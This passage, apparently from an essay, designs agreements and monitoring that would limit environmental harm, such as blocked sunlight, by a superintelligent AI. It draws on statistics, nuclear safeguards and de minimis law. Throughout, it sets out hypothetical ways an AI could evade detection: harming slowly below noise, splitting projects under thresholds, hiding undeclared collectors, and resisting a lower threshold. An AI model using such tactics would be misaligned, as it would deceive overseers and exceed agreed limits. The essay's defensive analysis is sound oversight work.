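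The people drafting an agreement wouldn't have to settle this dispute, because the puzzle comes from judging acts one at a time and they could judge the total harm instead. They would still have to be careful about dividing that total among the contributors. Kagan describes five people who together save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each of them with five lives, although all 25 would still have been saved if any one of them had left.

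Venkatesh raises a different difficulty, which is that even an act with large effects can make no difference if someone else would have done the same thing. He uses Bernard Williams's example of George, a scientist who knows that if he refuses a job developing chemical weapons, another scientist will take it. Two AIs could use this excuse at once. If each would have taken whatever sunlight the other left, comparing the actual world with one in which only one of them was absent would show no loss, whichever AI was removed. The no-AI baseline should therefore exclude every AI together, and blame should be divided only after that comparison.

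### Small decisions that nobody adds up

Small harms can also accumulate without anyone planning them. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the railway to Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains because people kept deciding, one trip at a time, to drive, fly or take the bus. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his point that a hundred consumers may each choose something without being willing to vote for the combined result.

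*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) extends the idea to nature. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions about small plots. No one planned the loss, and Odum thinks the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. The Florida Everglades also declined as people added canals, roads and wells one at a time.

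Humans could damage their own protected region by approving many small changes. An AI might openly ask permission for one more relay station near the Earth, then another, and each request could be reasonable. Odum wanted higher levels of government to consider whole systems, but he doubted that they would, because both politics and science reward people for solving small problems. A modest remedy would be to include the total number of stations, counting the new one, on every request, so that whoever approved the 400th would also have to decide whether 400 were acceptable.

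### Combining evidence from many places

Harm too small to detect at any single site can be obvious when observers combine readings from many sites. Suppose they measure temperature at 25 independent sites, and the AI's waste heat raises each reading by one standard error. No single site would look unusual, because chance alone produces a deviation at least that large about a third of the time.

If observers expect warming, they can add the deviations from all 25 sites. The total is 25 times one site's standard error. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard error of the total is only √25 = 5 times that of one site. The total is therefore 5 standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times.

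Adding the deviations works only if observers know the direction of the shifts. If the AI's activities warmed 13 sites by one standard error each and cooled the other 12 by the same amount, the total would be only 0.2 standard errors from zero. Observers could instead square each deviation before adding, as in the chi-square test described earlier. Without interference, the sum of 25 squares averages 25, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. These shifts raise the expected sum to 50, about 3.5 standard deviations above normal. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, this test detects the harm about 85 per cent of the time, whereas the plain sum detects it more than 99 per cent of the time if all the shifts are in the expected direction.

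Real sites are rarely independent, and the correlation between them matters more than the choice of test. If every pair of sites had a correlation of 0.2, the total would be only 2.1 standard errors from zero instead of 5. Adding sites would barely help, because even an unlimited number could not raise the figure above 1/√0.2, or about 2.2. Observers would do better to measure places and quantities whose natural variations are only weakly correlated, or to subtract the shared variation if they can measure it separately.

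The sites must also be chosen before anyone sees the readings. If an accuser picked the 25 warmest of 1,000 undisturbed sites, the total of those 25 readings would look nearly 12 standard errors too high by chance alone.

### How slowly an AI would have to work

An AI could also spread its harm over time. Whether that would help it depends on how the background noise behaves.

Take a steady warming of b degrees a year and independent yearly noise with a standard deviation of σ. After T years, the standard error of the measured trend is roughly σ√12/T^1.5. The warming reaches two standard errors when

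T = (48σ²/b²)^(1/3).

If σ is 0.1 °C and b is 0.01 °C a year, detection takes about 17 years, by which time the region has warmed by 0.17 °C. An AI that warmed the region at an eighth of that rate would escape detection for four times as long, about 68 years, but the region would then have warmed by only 0.08 °C, half as much. With noise of this kind, slower harm adds up to less before observers detect it.

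That is reassuring if only the final temperature matters, but less so if the harm builds up each year, as it would if the AI were taking sunlight. The excess warmth summed over every year before detection is about 1.4 degree-years for the faster AI and 2.8 for the slower one. The slower AI could therefore take more in total, even though the temperature change would be smaller when it was detected.

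The result for the final temperature reverses if the noise is a random walk, in which each year starts where the last one ended and takes a random step. Nothing then brings the temperature back to normal. If the steps have a standard deviation of s, the temperature typically drifts by s√T in T years, while the AI warms the region by bT. The AI's warming reaches twice the typical drift when T = 4s²/b². By then it totals 4s²/b, which is larger when b is smaller.

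Noise whose power is proportional to one over frequency falls between these two cases. In such noise, swings that last 10 to 100 years contribute as much variance as swings that last 1 to 10 years. A longer record averages out the quick swings but brings in slower ones that are just as large. The total harm the AI can do before it is detected is therefore the same however fast it acts.

The table compares the three. The random walk has steps of 0.02 °C, and the strength of the one-over-frequency noise is chosen so that detecting the faster warming also takes 16 years.

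| Type of noise | Warming of 0.01 °C a year | Warming of 0.00125 °C a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent each year | 17 years, 0.17 °C | 68 years, 0.08 °C |
| One over frequency | 16 years, 0.16 °C | 128 years, 0.16 °C |
| Random walk | 16 years, 0.16 °C | 1,024 years, 1.28 °C |

More generally, if the noise power is proportional to 1/f^α, where f is frequency, the total before detection is proportional to b raised to the power (1 − α)/(3 − α). That exponent is 1/3 for independent noise (α = 0), 0 for 1/f noise (α = 1) and −1 for a random walk (α = 2).

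The climate cannot follow a random walk forever, because a warmer planet radiates more heat and tends to cool again. But slow swings in the oceans make the climate's variation worse than the first row of the table, and observers who assumed that years were independent would be too confident. Drift in an instrument's calibration is more dangerous because nothing naturally corrects it. Observers can limit this drift by regularly checking the instrument against an absolute standard.

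### The cumulative-sum test

Fitting a trend can take decades, which is a slow way to find a change that began suddenly. Factories face the same problem when a machine goes slightly out of adjustment, and many use the cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

Observers first express each reading as z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline. They subtract an allowance k, add the result to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative:

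S(now) = max(0, S(before) + z − k)

The test raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. Undisturbed readings average zero, so subtracting the allowance k from each one pulls the sum back down and keeps ordinary noise from building up. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. The example below applies the test to eleven invented yearly readings.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
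| Reading z | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Running sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

The alarm goes off in year 11, even though no reading reached two standard deviations above the baseline. The sum started rising in year 3, which suggests roughly when the trouble began.

The allowance also makes small shifts hard to detect. If the AI causes a steady shift smaller than k, the sum falls on average and keeps returning to zero, so only a chance run of noise will set off the alarm. Observers could choose a smaller k, but they would then need a higher limit to avoid extra false alarms, and would take longer to detect large shifts. The next table gives the average time to an alarm under two settings with the same rate of false alarms, calculated with a standard approximation for independent readings.

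| Steady shift, in standard deviations | k = 0.5, h = 5 | k = 0.1, h = 14.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 940 years | 940 years |
| 0.1 | 415 years | 245 years |
| 0.25 | 142 years | 82 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 17 years |

Observers could run both settings at once, but they would get somewhat more false alarms. Monthly or daily readings would shorten the waits only if their errors were still independent. Neither setting would help much against an AI that shifted the readings by a tenth of a standard deviation and kept the shift at that size. A shift that kept growing would be easier to detect. With yearly noise of 0.1 °C and k = 0.5, the allowance is 0.05 °C, and a warming of 0.01 °C a year passes it after five years. The sum then climbs at an increasing rate.

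The test also needs a good estimate of the noise. If the noise drifts over time, a natural swing that lasts several years will look like a shift and trigger a false alarm.

### Slow theft from nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with slow theft for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. A country might divert that much all at once, or a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion.

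Inspectors compare what should be in a plant with what they find. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

The material balance is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the pipes. Suppose a plant measures its stock at the start and end of each month with a standard error of 3 kilograms each time, and measures the month's deliveries and shipments with a combined standard error of 1 kilogram. The month's balance then has a standard error of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 kilograms. A thief who takes 8 kilograms evenly over a year removes about 0.67 kilograms a month, which is far too little to detect from a monthly balance.

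Adding the twelve balances helps more than it would if their errors were independent. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so if inspectors overestimate it by 2 kilograms, the first month seems to gain 2 kilograms and the second seems to lose them. These errors cancel in the sum, leaving only the errors in the first and last stock measurements and in the twelve months of deliveries and shipments, so the standard error for the whole year is √(9 + 9 + 12), or 5.5 kilograms. The missing 8 kilograms are about 1.5 standard errors, whereas each month's share of the loss was only 0.15. If a thief took all 8 kilograms in one month, the monthly balance would be the better test, at 1.8 standard errors. Inspectors therefore need both monthly and yearly balances, and at large plants they draw up frequent balances and apply cumulative-sum tests to them.

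Accounting alone is still not enough at a large plant. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent of the material that passes through a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. For a plant that handles 7,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, that is 70 kilograms. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect a loss 95 per cent of the time only if the loss were at least 3.3 times the standard error, or about 230 kilograms, enough for more than 28 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and independent samples.

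A small discrepancy added up over many years at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, out of about 6,900 kilograms. The shortfall was about 3 per cent and averaged roughly 8 kilograms a year, enough for one bomb. Later that year, officials explained most of it. More plutonium had gone into the liquid waste than they had estimated, and some had decayed into another element. About 59 kilograms remained unexplained.

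Nobody has shown that anyone stole any of it. Random errors would have partly cancelled over 25 years, so a discrepancy this large pointed to a problem that kept pushing the total in the same direction. But a consistent error in estimating the waste would produce the same steady shortfall as repeated theft. Officials could tell the difference only by measuring the waste itself.

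## Writing a de minimis clause that is hard to exploit

Even if observers can add up small harms, they still need to know which ones the agreement forbids. It can't forbid them all, because every activity has some effect. A solar collector of 1 square kilometre, passing in front of the Sun at Mercury's distance, would block about 300 kilowatts of the 174 million gigawatts of sunlight the Earth receives. Under a total ban, that collector or even a lost bolt would be a breach. Either side could also use any dip in the readings as grounds for an accusation, since a dip of any size would be a breach if the AI had caused it.

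A de minimis clause prevents this by setting a size below which a harm does not count as a violation. The US Congress had a similar reason for exempting small imports from customs duty. *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (Casey, 2025) traces how that rule began as a measure for administrative efficiency and became a tool for freer trade. The 1938 version let officials waive a duty when collecting it would cost far more than it brought in. An example given at a 1953 congressional hearing was spending a dollar to collect 50 cents.

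### Where to put the floor

Negotiators could set the threshold at the smallest effect that instruments can detect or at the smallest effect that does damage. Either of these can be much larger than the other.

Damage may begin below the level that instruments can detect. For example, particles too small for NOAA's balloons to count might harm the ozone layer, and a clause that allowed any change the balloons can't detect would allow that harm. The clause could instead set its threshold where damage begins, but humans would then need another way to detect violations, such as inspecting the AI's machinery.

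For sunlight, by contrast, instruments can detect changes too small to do harm. On Drescher's simple estimate, a shade that blocked 100 ppm of sunlight would cool the Earth by only 0.005 °C. If the clause set its floor at the smallest detectable change, the floor would drop as instruments improved, leading to disputes over changes that hurt nobody.

A floor set by what instruments can detect also moves whenever the instruments change. With a better radiometer, a previously allowed amount of shade would become a breach. Losing a satellite would allow the AI more shade, so the AI would benefit when instruments failed. It is safer to write the floor in physical units, such as parts per million of sunlight, and choose the number by the damage it would permit. Detection limits should determine how humans check compliance and how much margin they leave for error.

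Damage depends on location and on what other people have already done, so even a well-chosen threshold can be wrong in a particular case. Parties can also arrange their activities to stay below it. Courts and governments have dealt with both problems.

### Bogs, forests and the splitting of projects

European law required governments to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approving them. Ireland exempted peat extraction below 50 hectares, new forests below 70 and land reclamation below 100. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled these thresholds unlawful because they were based only on size, ignoring a project's nature and location, and did not stop developers from splitting a large project into exempt parts.

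The case includes several ways to exploit a floor. In the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in rare plants and ancient remains, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites covering 256 hectares in all. The sites averaged only about 4 hectares each, so none needed an assessment. Ireland replied that 250 hectares was insignificant in an area of about 30,000. The court rejected this argument because the clearances had destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological remains.

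A project could also start small and grow. Peat extraction at Clonfinane Bog began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. By 1996, when someone first asked whether it needed an assessment, it had passed the threshold, and much of the damage an assessment might have prevented had presumably happened.

The forestry rule guarded against splitting by adding together all the adjacent land that the same developer had planted in the previous three years. But a developer could plant 69 hectares, wait a little over three years and plant 69 more. Different developers did not have to wait, so thirty of them, each planting 69.9 hectares, could have covered all 2,097 hectares of the Pettigo Plateau, a nearly untouched bog, without an assessment. That calculation is an illustration, and Ireland said that the actual planting there covered a very small area.

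Ireland argued that the European Commission, which brought the case, had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court answered that the Commission did not have to wait for harm, because the defect was in the wording of the law. People drafting an agreement with an AI should test their clause the same way, by asking before they sign what a party could do without breaking it.

The court allowed thresholds, and Ireland had a fair point that an assessment could cost more than a small turf cutter would earn. But a threshold that exempted every project of a certain type was lawful only if all those projects, taken together, were unlikely to have significant effects. This is a good test for any de minimis threshold. An AI could multiply its projects without limit, so a threshold for single projects could never pass this test on its own.

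One of the Commission's complaints, that intensive sheep farming had seriously degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland, failed for a different reason. The Commission did not show that keeping sheep was a "project" within the meaning of the law. An AI could likewise argue that a drifting cloud of dust, or the slow failure of old collectors, was not a project. The agreement should therefore count all the sunlight lost, whatever the cause.

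Ireland reduced the thresholds for forestry and peat in 2001, according to a summary by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* announced a new case on the grounds that people were still cutting significant amounts of peat without permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. Since 2020, Ireland's environmental regulator had taken action against private commercial sites above that size. So a 50-hectare threshold seems to have remained in practice, because officials pursued the large sites first. The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat* (2026) reports that operators without the required permits export 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about 40 million euros.

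### A billion parcels under 800 dollars

The American customs exemption shows how much a sensible de minimis limit can grow. Congress set the limit for ordinary goods at $1 in 1953 and raised it to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016. That is an 800-fold increase over a period in which consumer prices rose only about ninefold.

Under the U.S. Code, the exemption does not apply when someone sends a single order in separate lots to obtain it, and it covers only what one person imports on one day. This rule against splitting stops a buyer from dividing a 2,000-dollar order into three parcels, but it does not stop a company from sending a million parcels to a million buyers, since each is a separate order by a different person.

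Online retailers built their businesses around that difference. Brookings' *Small parcels, big problems* reports that exempt entries rose from fewer than 125 million in 2014 to more than 1.3 billion in 2024. Their total value grew from $50 million in 2012 to $54.5 billion in 2023, according to Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's *The Value of De Minimis Imports* (2024). Some Chinese companies also broke large shipments into smaller ones, according to a US trade commission report cited by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024).

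Some companies planned their shipments around the 800-dollar limit. Detroit Axle, a family-run distributor, brought Chinese-made car parts to a warehouse in Juárez, Mexico, and sent them to American customers in parcels that each qualified for the exemption. TaxProf Blog's *CIT Upholds Trump's Suspension of the De Minimis Tariff Exemption* (2026) says that the company used the limit as much as it practically could, as did many others.

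But most parcels were far below the limit. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, points out that the average one was worth 54 dollars, so a typical parcel would have been exempt even under the old 200-dollar rule. It attributes the boom mainly to the tariffs that the United States imposed on Chinese goods from 2018, which made the exemption much more valuable. An exemption that nobody bothers to exploit today may be heavily exploited once the rules for everything above it become stricter, or once sunlight becomes scarce.

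*Trade court upholds Trump's elimination of 'de minimis' import exemption* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that President Trump put the lost revenue at 10.8 billion dollars in 2024. That is about 8 dollars for each of 1.3 billion entries, an amount officials might reasonably have ignored on any one parcel.

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that ending the exemption would cost Americans 10.9 to 13.0 billion dollars, with poorer households losing disproportionately. Detroit Axle told the court that the change threatened its profitability and its whole way of operating. An AI that had built an industry around a high threshold would have equally strong reasons to resist lowering it, so humans should set a low threshold from the start.

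Trump suspended the exemption for Chinese goods in 2025, and for goods from all countries from 29 August that year. He relied on an emergency law that the Supreme Court later held did not allow him to impose tariffs. Three judges of the US Court of International Trade still upheld the suspension in August 2026, in *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com*. The emergency law lets a president cancel a "privilege", and Congress had used that word for the exemption. Customs officials had already issued their own rules in June 2026 suspending the exemption indefinitely, and Congress has repealed it from 1 July 2027.

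The outcome depended on one word in a statute. An agreement with an AI should therefore describe its de minimis floor as a permission that humans can withdraw. Raising the floor should require the same formal consent as changing any other part of the agreement.

### Small sources where the air is nearly full

In the United States, a company that wants to build a large new source of pollution in an area with acceptable air must show that the source will not cause or contribute to a breach of the air-quality limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created significant impact levels so that a company could skip a full analysis of all the sources together if its new plant's predicted effect on the surrounding air was below the level.

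In 2010 the agency set levels for fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. For the yearly average in most areas, the level was 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre, when the legal limit was 15. Suppose, with invented figures, that the air in a valley already contained 14.2 micrograms per cubic metre. Four new plants that each added 0.25 would raise it to 15.2 and break the limit, even though each plant was below the level and none would have broken the limit alone. If the air already contained 14.9, one exempt plant would be enough to break the limit.

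The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the court's 2013 opinion, the agency conceded that parts of the rule were flawed because they gave permit officials no freedom to demand a fuller analysis when they had reason to think a small source would help break a limit. The court struck out those parts and sent them back to the agency, without deciding whether the agency could ever exempt small sources in this way.

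A related exemption excused companies from measuring the existing air if their predicted effect was small. An excused company could have built in a place where nobody knew how close the air was to the limit. The court held that the agency had no authority to grant this exemption, as the law firm Skadden (2013) explains, and the agency deleted it that December in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (EPA, 2013).

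The shortcut survived in a weaker form. In 2018 the agency recommended new levels but let permit officials depart from them, and in 2020 the same court dismissed a challenge because the advice was not binding. That discretion is useful among humans, but with a superintelligence it would lead to arguments over every exception, and the AI would probably argue better than the humans.

### Three repairs

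The most direct fix is a cumulative cap, which limits the sum of all harms, including those that are individually exempt. Splitting a project does not help a party evade the cap, because the pieces add up to the same total. Spreading the pieces among several agents or over many years does not help either, provided the cap covers all the agents and never resets.

A cap on the total requires someone to count everything. A customs officer can save time by ignoring a 5-dollar parcel, but under a cap someone would have to record it. A cap can also start a race, because whoever builds first uses up the allowance. Two AIs might both hurry to launch collectors that neither needed yet. Negotiators could give each AI a share in advance, but then nothing would be left for one that arrived later. A cap on the total can also still allow heavy harm to one place.

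A second repair limits the total each party may do in a fixed period. The European Union sets such a limit on the small subsidies that governments may grant without the European Commission's approval. Since 2024 the ceiling has been 300,000 euros per company from each member state over any three years. Companies under common control count as one, so an owner with ten subsidiaries gets only one allowance. If a new grant would pass the ceiling, the whole grant loses the exemption, including the part below the ceiling.

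This works only if officials know who controls whom and what each company has already received. The total a company can receive also has no limit over time, because the allowance renews. A company that received the maximum from one government for 99 years would collect 9.9 million euros, and one that received it from all 27 governments could collect 8.1 million every three years. Any number of independent companies can do the same.

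Control would be much harder to define for AI systems. Two copies of one program might have separate owners and still make the same choices without communicating, so a rule based on ownership would treat them as separate parties. Humans could avoid this problem by treating all AI systems as one party and letting them divide the allowance among themselves. That is unfair to a careful AI if another uses too much, but it gives each AI a reason to watch the others.

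The third repair is to lower the threshold when many small effects coincide. EU law prohibits agreements between companies that appreciably restrict competition. In a 2014 notice, the European Commission said it generally considers an agreement between competitors too minor to do so if their combined market share is at most 10 per cent. For companies that do not compete with each other, such as a brewer and a pub, the limit is 15 per cent each. But if several brewers tie pubs to their own beer, a newcomer may find few pubs left to supply, even though no single brewer controls many. Where such parallel agreements shut out competitors, both thresholds drop to 5 per cent. The Commission considers it unlikely that competitors will be shut out when the agreements cover less than 30 per cent of the market.

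A falling floor is meant to address the problem in the valley with four new plants, where each effect matters more because of the others. Its main drawback is uncertainty, since a company that is exempt one day can lose its exemption the next because of what its rivals have done. The lower floor still doesn't limit the total, because twenty suppliers with 4.9 per cent each would cover 98 per cent of the market.

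The floor could instead shrink smoothly if, for example, each new project could take at most 2 per cent of whatever remains of a 50 ppm allowance. The first could block 1 ppm, the second 0.98 and the hundredth about 0.14. The total would approach 50 ppm but never reach it. But later projects would get very little, and the AI would have even more reason to build early.

The table applies these rules to an invented case. AI systems start ten projects a year for a century, each as large as the rule allows, and never remove any.

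| Rule | Sunlight lost after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Floor of 1 ppm per project, and nothing else | 1,000 ppm |
| The same floor, with a ceiling of 5 ppm per party in any three years: one party | about 170 ppm |
| The same floor and ceiling: ten independent parties | 1,000 ppm |
| Floor that falls to 0.1 ppm once the total reaches 25 ppm | about 122 ppm |
| Floor of 1 ppm and a cap of 50 ppm that restarts every ten years | 500 ppm |
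| Floor of 1 ppm and a cap of 50 ppm from a fixed date | 50 ppm |

The ceiling doesn't stop ten parties because each starts only one project a year, which comes to 3 ppm in three years. The fixed cap is the only rule in the table that works regardless of how many parties there are or how long they wait, so the clause should rely mainly on it.

### A model clause for sunlight

The numbers in this clause are illustrations, and negotiators would have to choose their own.

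1. The parties compare the sunlight reaching the Earth with what would have reached it without any AI activity since the date of signing. That date never changes.
2. A project that blocks at most 1 ppm of this sunlight is not a breach by itself, provided that the AI declares it before building it. Larger projects need human consent. Humans may withdraw the permission for small projects that the AI has not yet built.
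3. The shade from all AI activity together, including exempt projects, must not exceed 50 ppm on average over any day, at any place on the Earth.
4. All AI systems share this cap. Anything that takes the total above it is a breach in full, however small it is.
5. Undeclared shade is a breach at any size.

Under the third rule, fifty full-sized projects use up the cap, and a fifty-first is a breach. Without the rule, 1,000 such projects could lawfully take 0.1 per cent of the sunlight, about as much as the Sun's output changes over its 11-year cycle. The AI could instead build 5,000 projects of 0.01 ppm, but together they would also use up the cap, so the parties would seldom need to argue about where one project ends and another begins.

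The wording about days and places closes two gaps. If the cap applied to the average over a year, the AI could block the Sun completely for 26 minutes each year, which is 50 ppm of the year. A daily average limits a complete block to about four seconds in any one day. If the cap applied only to the Earth as a whole, machinery hovering close to the planet might keep one region in the dark. Fifty ppm of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun is about 6,400 square kilometres, roughly four times the area of London.

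The fifth rule reserves the floor for activities the AI is open about, so that it cannot hide a project and then claim, once someone finds it, that it was too small to matter. This may seem harsh for an accident like a lost bolt, so negotiators could reasonably add an exception for accidents that the AI reports promptly.

A cap of 50 ppm is still generous in absolute terms, since it amounts to about 8.7 million megawatts of the Earth's sunlight, a little under half the power humanity now uses. A change of that size would have a tiny effect on the climate. For harms that build up, such as metals settling in soil, the agreement would need to cap the accumulated amount as well as the daily rate.

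The cap is also too small to check by measuring sunlight alone. Comparing two absolute measurements has a standard error of about 141 ppm, as calculated earlier, which is nearly three times the cap. Observers would instead have to count the collectors, using the AI's declarations and their own probes, and calculate how much sunlight each one blocks.

The count also has errors. If the estimate for each of fifty 1 ppm projects could be wrong by 10 per cent, and the errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by only about 0.7 ppm. If every estimate were 10 per cent too low for the same reason, such as a mistake about how the collectors tilt, the true total would be about 5 ppm higher than the count. Humans could allow for a shared error like this by requiring the AI to stop when the count reaches 45 ppm.

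They could not allow for collectors they had not found. The total shade would have to reach about 280 ppm before the sunlight record showed it at two standard errors, so an AI that had openly used its 50 ppm might hide another 230 ppm. By Drescher's estimate, the full 280 ppm would cool the Earth by 0.01 to 0.02 °C.

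## Deciding whether the agreement was broken

Even if the clause is clear, someone has to decide whether the AI broke it, and the evidence will rarely be conclusive. How much to trust an alarm depends on how accurate the test is and how often the AI breaks the agreement.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose violations occur in 1 per cent of years, and a yearly test detects 80 per cent of them but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, the test would detect 8 of the 10 violations and give about 50 false alarms, so only about 14 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An accuser who knew only the false-alarm rate might think, after an alarm, that the AI was 95 per cent likely to be guilty.

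The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on how often violations occur. It would be 64 per cent if they occurred in 10 per cent of years, but less than 2 per cent if they occurred in 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows this base rate for a superintelligence, because none has ever kept or broken an agreement. The two sides could more easily agree on the test's error rates. They could run the test on records from before the agreement to count false alarms, then add a simulated shade to the same records to see how often the test detected it.

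A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, if two tests both raised an alarm, there would be a violation 72 per cent of the time, and if three did, 98 per cent of the time. But only 64 per cent of violations would set off both tests, and 51 per cent would set off all three.

It is hard to make the tests independent. Suppose a slow swing in the oceans often causes the false alarms, so that half the time, a false alarm on one test comes with a false alarm on the other. When both tests gave an alarm, there would then be a violation only about 21 per cent of the time. Observers who get an alarm from temperature should therefore check it against something like sunlight, which the oceans do not affect.

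If observers tested 100 independent quantities each year, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each test, they would average five false alarms a year and have a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one. Cutting each test's false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would reduce the yearly chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a test that previously detected 80 per cent of violations would then detect only 21 per cent.

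Observers can do better if the harm lasts long enough to measure twice. They could test all 100 quantities at 5 per cent, then take new measurements of the few that gave alarms and test those at 1 per cent. The overall chance of a false accusation would again be about 5 per cent, but they would detect 45 per cent of violations instead of 21. They need new measurements because the old data would still contain any chance fluctuation that set off the first alarm.

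The parties need to fix the thresholds and the follow-up test in advance, as with the choice of statistical method. An accuser who could choose afterwards among five analyses, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one that wrongly indicated a breach when the AI had kept the agreement.

### The yellow rain accusation

In 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins as weapons in South-east Asia. Aircraft had allegedly sprayed villages with a yellow material that fell like rain and killed thousands of people. According to Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, the US government relied heavily on samples of the yellow material and on interviews with alleged victims and witnesses, most of them Hmong refugees from Laos. It also had chemical analyses reporting fungal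 poisons in some samples. American reports listed about 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1982.

At first, the symptoms the refugees described did not match any known weapon. According to the magazine Fungi, army toxicologist Sharon Watson noticed in July 1981 that they resembled the effects of trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota found three of these poisons in samples from an alleged attack site, in amounts and mixtures not known in nature. This was serious evidence because it seemed to confirm a specific explanation of the symptoms.

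Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. They were full of pollen, which would be a very poor way to spread poison. According to the history of science magazine Distillations, the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest the protein inside and leave the shell. In *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union?* (1983), a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson, Meselson added that the spots matched bee droppings in size, colour and texture, and covered areas about as large as those beneath massive flights of bees. His opponent, Schwartzstein, objected that toxic substances do not come out of bees.

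The objection was fair, because bees could explain the spots without explaining the poisons. Meselson's team replied that the spotted leaves did not contain significantly more of the poisons than plants elsewhere in the region. Meselson also thought that the Minnesota laboratory had accidentally contaminated a sample.

In 1984 Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee expert from Yale, were standing in the open when bees passed over and left about 200 spots per square metre on their clothes and Land Rover. *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, a newspaper report from that April, reports that a State Department official had acknowledged for the first time that bees might have played a part. Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues pointed out that nobody had produced a medically authenticated victim or a munition from any of the alleged attacks.

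Bees are by far the better explanation for the yellow material. The Hmong may still have been attacked, as many survivors maintain, but the accusation was that yellow rain carried toxins, and the evidence for that was weak.

The accusers' main mistake was to treat samples as evidence of an attack before they knew what ordinary leaves in the region looked like. If bees deposit yellow spots everywhere, witnesses will find them near a village whether or not anyone has attacked it. When inspectors take a suspicious sample under an agreement with an AI, they should also take samples from places with no suspected harm, and send both kinds to several laboratories without saying which is which.

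### The smelter at Trail

The United States and Canada handled a dispute over smoke more carefully. A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, stood about seven miles from the border. By 1930 it was releasing about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, mostly as sulphur dioxide, and the fumes drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State. Farmers there blamed the fumes for dying trees and poor crops.

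The farmers had other troubles. Murray (1972), in *The Trail Smelter Case*, describes a drought that cut annual rainfall from about 17 inches to 9.6 in 1929, and a forest fire that destroyed nearly all the commercial timber between Trail and the town of Marcus. Their local smelter had closed in 1921. A joint commission of the two countries assessed the damage through 1931 at $350,000. Temby and Munton, in *The International Joint Commission and Air Pollution*, call this a political compromise, since the farmers wanted $750,000 and the company wanted to pay little or nothing.

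The two governments then asked a tribunal of three jurists, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, to judge any damage from 1932 onwards. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reprints its decisions of 1938 and 1941. Experts on both sides agreed that the trees were in poor condition. The United States' witnesses mainly blamed the fumes, while Canada's blamed insects, disease, drought, logging and fire. The tribunal thought they were all honest but suspected each side had overemphasised the causes it favoured. It quoted a judge in an earlier smelter case who had learned more from what such witnesses had seen than from their opinions about the cause of the damage.

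Automatic recorders gave the tribunal better evidence. The gas they measured thinned out very quickly until about 16 miles downstream from the smelter, and more slowly after that. There is no reason to expect damage from drought or insects to follow this pattern. The recorders also often detected the gas almost simultaneously at places many miles apart, so it could not simply have drifted along the ground, as witnesses for both sides had assumed it did. The tribunal concluded that the gas travelled high above the valley and came down when the morning sun stirred the air.

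To estimate crop losses, the tribunal compared harvests inside the affected area with those outside it and consulted the gas and weather records. For the trees, it had studies of growth rings, sulphur in the needles and the number of cones. The cone counts closely followed the health of the trees, so the tribunal rejected a claim that fumes stopped trees from producing seed in any way other than by killing or weakening them.

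Nobody had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932, when the period in dispute began, so the tribunal had to work from a survey made in 1927 and 1928 and subtract what fire, fumes and insects had destroyed since. It complained that the lack of a 1932 survey had made its task unnecessarily difficult.

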